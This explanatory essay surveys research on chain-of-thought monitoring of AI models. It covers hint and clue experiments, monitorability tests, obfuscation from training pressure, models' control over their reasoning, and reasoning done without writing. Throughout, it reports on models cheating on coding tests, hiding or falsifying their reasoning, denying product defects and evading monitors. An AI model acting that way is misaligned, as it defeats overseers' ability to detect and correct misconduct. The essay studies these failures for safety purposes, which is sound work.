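Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may be worth monitoring. The first is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to carry out some harmful tasks. A model trying to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed would probably have to plan at length, and part of the plan would have to appear in the text. They think many of the most severe harms would also require written planning, though they call this an open question.

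An agent could add the extra zero to the payment script without any written reasoning, because the change takes only one token. Even when a task needs written reasoning, the part the agent has to write may not reveal a harmful motive. For example, an agent converting a long script from euros to cents might only need to write out its arithmetic.

The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down things they could have kept out of the text. Korbak and colleagues quote one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The Hugging Face attacker noted that it lacked authorisation, though it didn't need to write this to break into anything. This habit can change with the next model. Korbak and colleagues don't consider it robust, and they say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from habit and how much from necessity.

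Investigators can still learn things from written reasoning that a log of actions wouldn't show. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. In one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. An investigator who reruns an agent in a constructed situation can therefore sometimes see that it has recognised the test, but an agent may also recognise the test without writing so.

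### A false account can still give a model away

Faithfulness means that the written reasoning describes what really produced the answer, and monitorability means that a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from what the monitor sees.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an invented example of reasoning that is unfaithful but still informative. A model gets a maths problem that is too hard for it, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". After failing to solve the problem, it writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, which makes 16. It works on the original problem some more, then writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The account is unfaithful because there was no dream, but nobody who read it would think the model had solved the problem, and the text contains the steps of the clue.

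Conversely, a monitor can fail to judge reasoning that does matter to a model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. One model claimed that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted this claim, even though they had the code, the reference answer and the reasoning. The claim was wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it.

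The jury did badly in general. For one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, it got the exact label right 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Yet some evidence connected DeepSeek-14B's stated reasoning to its answers. When the researchers altered activations linked to the step of identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. Li and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the reasoning was faithful, but it does suggest that the jury was at least partly to blame for its poor results.

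### The hint experiment

The best-known evidence against trusting written reasoning is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Experiments of this type usually go as follows:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
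4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or a line of data attached to the question that gives the answer. According to Exame, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

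The score is a little imprecise because a model that is unsure of a multiple-choice question may choose the hinted answer by chance. Anthropic tried to correct for this, but METR thinks the correction may not work in every case. A 25% rate is also less damning when compared with how people did. None of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, although they were explaining their choices afterwards, while the models were writing as they worked.

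Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints. A false argument is more worrying than an omission because it may convince a monitor.

The experiment's hints were too easy to support the conclusion that a model planning something terrible would go unnoticed three times out of four. Understanding "the answer is A" takes no step-by-step reasoning, so the necessity argument gives no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. When METR tested three hints from Anthropic's earlier work, every model could interpret them with at least 99% confidence without writing anything.

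### What happens when the hint is hard to use

METR therefore wrote 131 harder clues and repeated the test. Some required several steps of arithmetic or solving a brainteaser. METR paired the clues with maths questions that had whole-number answers, and kept only questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. Guessing correctly was nearly impossible, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue.

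METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors. Under Anthropic's stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models remained unreliable even on hard clues because they showed the steps without saying that they came from the clue.

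METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the trivial clues, which is surprising because models seldom acknowledged them. One likely reason is that the transcript looks odd when a model can't solve a problem and then suddenly produces the right number.

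These results are impressive, but the task was easier than real monitoring in a few ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used what it called a "rather unnatural" prompt to make models use them. METR recognised that this may also have made the models mention the clues more. Ordinary work also doesn't usually include an impossible problem that serves as a giveaway. A monitor that clears 96.2% of innocent runs would wrongly flag about 380,000 of the ten million daily transcripts in the earlier cost example, compared with 10,000 for the hypothetical monitor in that example.

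Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test for another reason. A network does many things in parallel, and a written account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They tested three small open models and sampled each question 128 times. If n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is

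1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the Stanford professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% for k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference.

Some of that rise comes simply from counting more runs. A model that mentions the hint in one run out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 independent runs about 81% of the time. A monitor in deployment reads only one run, so it has a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. An investigator who can rerun the agent has a chance closer to 81%. This is a real advantage over questioning a person, but she can use it only after something has made her suspicious.

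Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change an answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions the hint. A monitor might then notice that the reasoning leans oddly towards one answer but be unable to tell why.

The hint experiment shows that a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct doesn't prove that the model behaved well. A plan to commit fraud is useful evidence if a monitor finds one, but if it finds nothing, the agent may be innocent or the misconduct may have needed no written reasoning.

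### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Hints cover only one kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Guan and colleagues, describes a much broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find the reason for the change in behaviour.
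- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use outputs with a property that researchers can measure independently, such as code that cheats. The monitor has to predict the property. The coding tasks with no honest solution belong here.

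The tests also differ in subject. Some cover ordinary work with no misconduct, while others cover bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), or misbehaviour such as lying and cheating.

OpenAI scores the results with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. This is the same as multiplying them:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases cleared)

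A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, because it clears no honest runs, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how rare misconduct is, so the monitor in the earlier cost example would score about 0.9, even though only one in 1,100 of its flags was right.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions and final outputs. Monitors also did better when they were stronger or reasoned for longer, and they improved faster when they could read the chain of thought. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models to be "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The clearest exception was Scruples, a sycophancy test where monitorability was very low. The necessity argument may explain this, since agreeing with a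 user takes little reasoning.

The longer a model reasoned, the easier it was to monitor. To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power for the initial training of the largest as for the smallest. It gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, then compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

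The toy model shows why this might happen. If it could do five steps per run instead of three, it would need to write only one intermediate result for the same nine-step calculation. If it could do nine, it wouldn't need to write any. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can stay out of the text.

A developer could apply this finding by choosing the smaller model and letting it write more. This takes extra computation and may give slightly worse results, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax." Users may also wait longer, though OpenAI didn't measure this. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. Separately, two of OpenAI's large training runs did little to change monitorability.

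OpenAI also tried asking the model about its work afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying, whereas an employer who asks the programmer about the extra zero hears only the reply.

OpenAI ran these tests mostly on its own models, and each covers one narrow behaviour in an artificial setting. The company acknowledges that models may recognise the tests and that the results may not carry over to real misconduct.

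### Results from 2026

More recent evidence is less favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra often writes shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The concern about evasion rests largely on such tests, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, so the decline in monitorability doesn't mean that Astra is hiding misconduct in ordinary use. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute.

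The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar across several developers' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Part of the difficulty is that monitors often misjudge the reasoning they read. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The monitors averaged 0.637 in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. The average rose to 0.796 when the researchers supplied the correct final answer.

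Most of that improvement came from comparing conclusions, not from better checking of the reasoning. Having the correct answer did not detectably help the monitors on the 24 solutions that reached it through a mistaken argument. When the researchers told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of such solutions the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points.

Those 24 solutions resemble the misconduct that is hardest to catch, where the result looks fine but the model reached it in the wrong way. The comparison isn't exact, since an honest mistake in physics is subtler than a sentence about cheating. But a monitor may read an argument without following it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail even when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone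 wrong.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. This is the reverse of what OpenAI found in 2025. It is only one simulation, and OpenAI's account gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The monitor may have accepted excuses in the agent's reasoning.

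AISI also warns that the two models may share blind spots because they come from the same family. It could have checked for these by giving the transcripts to another company's model, but OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models on the full reasoning. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

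## Whether training keeps the reasoning readable

GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, although OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. This can happen because a model learns how to write its reasoning during training, even if no one at the company is thinking about that. A programmer who mutters to herself while she works will probably still do it next year, but a model's habits can change from one version to the next, and every copy of the new version shares the change.

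### How a reward reaches the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model usually tries the same task several times. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software compares the scores with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(zᵢ, oᵢ | x)

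Here x is the task, zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and the output in attempt i, rᵢ is the attempt's score, and r̄ is the average score. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The reasoning is part of the formula even when the grader sees only the output, so training changes the reasoning as well as the output.

A made-up coding task shows why it matters what the grader sees. The tests are poor enough that an agent can pass them by cheating.

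| Attempt | Reasoning | Code | Score from the tests alone | Score if talk of cheating is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works on the problem | Honest, fails | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "I'll return the answers the tests expect" | Cheats, passes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "I'll write the function now" | Cheats, passes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Works on the problem | Honest, passes | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the tests, attempts 2 and 3 score the same, so training doesn't favour the silent cheat over the open one. With the penalty added, it does. Attempt 4 also scores well under the penalty, and on an easy task the model might learn to work honestly. On a hard task, honest successes are rare, so most of the attempts that get rewarded are silent cheats. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model's bad thoughts can teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving, which researchers call obfuscation. *Monitorability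 Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as one of its starting points.

Developers can grade a model's written reasoning by accident even when they know the risk. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly done this during reinforcement learning for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, says that Anthropic has made the same mistake and suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's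 models did.

### Pressure that nobody aimed at the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning away from the grader removes the penalty in the table's last column, but training can still change the reasoning because the same weights produce both it and the final answer. If graders mark down final reports that admit to shortcuts, the model learns to leave such admissions out of its reports and may start leaving them out of its reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Hadida and colleagues in which a model that had learned obfuscation from output grading alone also obfuscated on tasks it had never trained on. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, also reports obfuscation where nothing in the training penalised the reasoning.

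A model's reasoning is also getting harder to distinguish from its output. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI is trying to keep the two separate, but this is harder because it has to supervise many of those messages.

Cost pressures can also make reasoning less readable. Companies pay for every token of reasoning, so they have a reason to score a correct attempt higher when it is shorter. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a reward like this. An AI judge gave each chain of thought a combined rating from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48, while the typical chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to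 24.

That is a small loss for cutting two-thirds of the text, much of which was probably padding. But the test used exam questions that involved no misconduct. A remark such as "this is arguably cheating" doesn't help a model reach its answer, so rewarding brevity encourages the model to leave out remarks that would be useful for monitoring.

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, and a new model can pick up the older one's style of reasoning along with its skills. If graders had pushed the older model to leave things out of its reasoning, the new one might do the same, even if its developer has never graded the new model's reasoning.

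Training on text about monitoring can also make a model's reasoning less revealing. In an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), GPT-OSS-120B first learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents then described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if it was caught. None of the documents contained an example of evasive reasoning. The model kept denying defects, but its reasoning revealed less. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment, a monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials.

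Training data from the public internet now includes a good deal of writing about chain-of-thought monitoring. The effect is presumably much weaker there, since these documents are a tiny share of the text and nobody has first taught the model to deceive customers. Still, *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises OpenAI for leaving this possibility out of its account of Astra.

### How well models can control their reasoning

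All these pressures can change a model's reasoning without the model choosing to change it. A separate worry is that a model could change its reasoning deliberately if it had a reason to. In March 2026, OpenAI published a large test of CoT controllability, which is how well a model can alter the form or content of its chain of thought when told to.

The test, called CoT-Control, pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. In one example, the model must answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning. The test has more than 13,000 such tasks, and a model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models tested, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3,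 three Claude models, DeepSeek R1 and several other open-weight models.

Models scored very low when instructed to control their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives a range from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the same lowest score, for DeepSeek R1, but reports a highest score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference might be because OpenAI's maximum is for "any current frontier model", which could exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet as too old, but this is a guess. The same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instruction applied to their final output, so even on The Decoder's figures, the highest score for controlling reasoning was below the lowest score for controlling output.

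The models failed even though they understood the instructions. GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. Telling models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised scores by at most four percentage points.

The test measures how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, which isn't quite the same as how well it can hide things. A model may fail to write in lowercase on request and still be able to leave out an incriminating sentence, and being able to number its sentences doesn't mean it can hide anything. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that control over adding or restyling text mostly went with higher monitorability, while control over leaving things out sometimes went with lower monitorability. A single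 overall score is therefore a weak guide. OpenAI calls the tasks a proxy and describes the score as an early warning. It began publishing the score for each new model with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers control

In the March study, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer and as they went through more reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. If that held in general, the method developers use to make models better at reasoning would also make the reasoning harder to disguise.

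Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the March article, said in September that Astra's control had risen during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with OpenAI's earlier models.

The two results are compatible because the models were learning different things. The OLMo model learned to solve maths problems, and its chain of thought served only to get the answer. Astra trained in far more varied settings, where its reasoning is mixed up with messages that graders do see. Pachocki adds that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits earn reward, and these may differ between a small maths model and a large agent.

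Korbak also found that control rises closely with how much a model can do without writing anything down. A plausible reason is that a model that needs its chain of thought as working memory has little freedom over what it writes there, whereas one that can reach the answer without it can write whatever the instruction asks for. He was still looking for the cause, though, and a correlation across a few generations of models could have other explanations.

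A later OpenAI study covers the changes in training from GPT-5 to Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the company now attributes the loss of transparency to training methods, architecture and the wish to save computation, as well as to greater ability. Korbak gave a narrower explanation in September, when he blamed a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture. OpenAI also urges caution about the score, since in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

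So the March result was correct about the models it measured but a poor basis for predicting the next ones. OpenAI had said at the time that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its test results for Astra when it released the model on 3 September 2026, and the most striking figures concern control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives them for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

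| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise started before Astra. Sol's score was already more than nine times that of GPT-5.5, and Astra's was nearly four times Sol's.

It makes sense to compare chains of thought of similar length, because a model has more chances to break the rule in a longer one. If a model broke the rule in 5% of its sentences, independently, it would get through ten sentences without a mistake 60% of the time, but through fifty only 8% of the time. For the same reason, Astra's 60.9% isn't comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking, because the 0.3% is for chains of thought of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. The table may understate the change, since Astra needs fewer tokens for the same work and so has less text to control.

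Astra's control over its reasoning is also uneven. It can follow most instructions about its reasoning, but it seemed unable to make that reasoning easier to monitor when OpenAI asked it to. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats this as a puzzle.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company takes the trend seriously and will look for ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning. The system card adds that if later generations decline as much, OpenAI would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI hopes to reverse the rise in control in future training runs.

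*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI should already have lost some of that confidence. Part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from reading Astra's reasoning. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. But the number of flags can fall either because a model behaves better or because it writes down less of its reasoning.

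This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to everything OpenAI measured. The monitors the company uses in practice check the tool calls and outputs as well as the reasoning, and monitors given only the actions did better with Astra than with earlier models. An agent that deletes a database has to send the command, however little it writes beforehand. The loss is worst for misconduct that doesn't show in the actions, such as deliberately doing badly on a test.

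OpenAI attributes the decline more to growing ability than to anything it did to the reasoning, but nobody outside the company can check this. The same post gives several reasons for doubt. The drop was larger than the earlier trend would suggest, and, by its author's reading of the results, it was concentrated in tests where a model would have something to lose if anyone read its reasoning. Astra's design had also changed in a way that lets it do somewhat more computation before it writes each token. The author adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst one if true, because a company can undo a training mistake, but if ability alone makes models harder to read, each better model will be less readable than the last.

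### Training the reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues offer the best evidence that the decline isn't inevitable. They begin with what a monitor needs. Reading a chain of thought helps only if it makes the output easier to predict than the prompt alone does. The standard measure of this is conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for uncertainty, X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output. The measure is zero if reading the chain of thought doesn't help someone who has seen the prompt predict the output.

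To turn this into a reward, the researchers have the model make n attempts at a prompt. They then check how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from all n attempts:

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log ( (1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Dividing by the output's length, |oᵢ|, keeps long outputs from getting a higher reward just for being long. Suppose there are four attempts, each with a one-token output. If the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the first output's reward is ln(0.8 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07. If all four chains of thought are equally vague and the output has a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward is 0.

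The method doesn't need examples of misconduct or a monitor. In other work, rewarding a model directly for helping a monitor has brought only small and inconsistent gains, and the model could learn to fool that particular monitor.

A high score still doesn't guarantee reasoning that a monitor can use. The Anwar and colleagues paper on information theory shows why by splitting the measure in two:

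I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Y is the property being monitored, such as whether a piece of code cheats. Training could raise only the last term, for example by making the reasoning include the variable names but nothing about cheating. The model could also raise the score by inventing a private encoding between its reasoning and its outputs. To discourage that, the newer method penalises the model for responding to a given chain of thought differently from how it did before training, so that words that used to lead to honest code still do. The method also concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the attempts, since one opaque plan can do more harm than many clear ones can prevent.

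The researchers tested it on models whose reasoning they had damaged on purpose. One was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. Another was the model that denied product defects.

| Model | Measure | Damaged | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
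| Coding model | Other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer-support model | Defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-support model | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates gives how often misconduct goes uncaught. For the coding model, uncaught cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. For the customer-support model, uncaught denials fell from about 34% of cases with a defect to about 2%.

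The penalty was important. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the attempts in which the model hadn't cheated.

The third damaged model had learned to be brief. On the science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. It recovered 42% on a broader exam and 24% on competition maths. The paper's abstract says the method recovers "most or all" of what was lost. That is a generous description of the last two results, and of the coding model's, since the monitor still misses most of that model's cheating.

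Results on undamaged models were more modest. When a small reasoning model faced harmful requests, two monitors' balanced accuracy at predicting whether its response would be safe rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three benchmarks. In another test, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning grew from about 71 sentences to 115 under the looser of two settings. Readable reasoning uses more tokens, which the reward for brevity was meant to save.

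Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than franker accounts of bad behaviour. The coding model mostly stopped writing reasoning that led to cheating and went back to reasoning that led to correct code. This is welcome, but it means the method changes the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. A developer who wants to know what a suspicious model was doing should therefore read its transcripts before using the method.

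These are small or medium-sized models with faults that the researchers had put there themselves. It is not yet known whether the method would work on Astra or whether its effects would survive further training. But the result counts against the view that readability can only decline. OpenAI says it is also looking for ways to train models to be easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things.

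### Readability as a choice

If training can make a model's reasoning less readable, and perhaps restore its readability, then how readable future models are depends partly on what developers will give up for it. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers weigh monitorability in training and design decisions. Some forty researchers from competing companies and other organisations signed that paper, including people on both sides of September's argument over Astra, as TNW (2026) points out.

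OpenAI's main practice is to withhold the model's reasoning from its automatic graders during training. An auditor could check this by looking through the training records to see what each grader received. But a developer who follows the rule can't directly train away ugly or sloppy reasoning, while a rival who grades reasoning can, and might get a tidier product sooner. The rule also doesn't address indirect pressure or rewards for brevity, and OpenAI has broken it by accident.

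OpenAI has also made a commitment about results. The system card says the company won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well behaved. The card doesn't give the limit. Until OpenAI does, it can decide after each new model, when it has already paid for the training, whether the decline was too large.

Several OpenAI researchers wanted rules for the whole industry. Korbak hoped that the leading developers would jointly promise never to train an unmonitorable model at the largest scale. Micah Carroll called for shared limits on how far monitorability may fall. The difficulty is that keeping reasoning readable makes a developer's own models slower or more expensive, while everyone shares the benefit. Pachocki feared that mistaken reports about Astra would start "a race into unmonitorability", with other companies abandoning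 readable reasoning because they believed OpenAI already had. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests parallel commitments rather than a formal agreement, for legal reasons. It doesn't specify those reasons, but competition law is the likely one.

Carroll expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, since the harm that a slightly misaligned model can do grows with its abilities. Carroll also thinks that careless developers will soon hit the same limit, because nobody will want to use a system that has become unreliable. That seems optimistic, since customers notice better answers at once but may never find out that the reasoning behind them has become harder to check.

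A law could apply the same standard to every company it covers. The policy writer Dean Ball wants legislation that would let independent experts examine developers' design decisions and report what they think to the government and the public. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Both proposals would have to work without a good measure of monitorability. The researcher Alex Mallen pointed out during the dispute over Astra that excellent tests of monitorability might be enough to reassure outsiders, but that they don't exist yet and look very hard to build. The controllability score is a poor substitute, and a company legally required to pass a fixed test would be tempted to train for it. A national law would also leave foreign competitors free to save on tokens.

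For now, outsiders learn how readable a model's reasoning is from what its developer publishes and what employees are willing to say. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been raising concerns about monitorability inside the company. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the conflicting accounts. Korbak says his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to their safety concerns.

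## Reasoning that is never written down

A model doesn't have to write down a step that it can carry out within a single run, so a developer could end up with less to read even after keeping every grader away from the chain of thought. An ordinary model needs less text as it gets better at working things out internally, and leading models already do more reasoning without writing it down. Designers can also build a model that passes its internal numbers from one step to the next, so that even long reasoning needs no text, but such designs have mostly stayed in research papers.

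### Measuring what a model can do without writing

To measure how well a model reasons without writing out a chain of thought, researchers give it a problem and make it answer immediately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) did this with a very simple task, in which a model looks up numbers and adds them to a running total. Several large open models, including Kimi K2 with its roughly one trillion weights, failed when they had to do more than six of these steps at once. They managed many more steps when they could write out their reasoning.

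The models probably had enough layers to do better, since eight numbers can be added in pairs in three rounds and models of this size have dozens of layers. They may not have learned to use them well, in which case a better-trained model could do more with the same number of layers.

Britain's AISI uses harder problems, from mathematics competitions, and reports a time horizon. This is how long a problem takes a person when the model, answering without written reasoning, gets such problems right half the time. A common way to find a time horizon is to fit a curve such as

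P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer problems.

OpenAI's system card gives AISI's results as 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If β were 1, Astra would solve about 76% of ten-minute problems without writing anything, and Sol about 26%. The press figures are somewhat higher, at about 40 and 6 minutes, but in both sets Astra's result is roughly seven to nine times Sol's.

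The minutes measure how long a person would take, since the model answers almost at once. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and recalling an answer takes no reasoning. Copying a model's weights out of a company is also very different from solving a competition problem, because the plan has to adapt to what happens along the way. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

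Even so, the argument that dangerous plans have to appear in written reasoning will weaken over time. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that as models do more of their reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it down, and a harmless-looking chain of thought will then be weaker evidence of safety.

### Why better base models need less text

A base model is what a developer has after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. Developers measure its quality by perplexity:

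perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The xᵢ are the N tokens of a text the model hasn't seen. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), OpenAI's study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra, connects this number to monitoring. The study found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become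 more intelligent.

A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to do more reasoning without writing it down. The likely reason is that written text often gives answers without the working. To give a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication before it writes the next token. Each improvement in prediction may therefore come partly from learning to do more unwritten reasoning.

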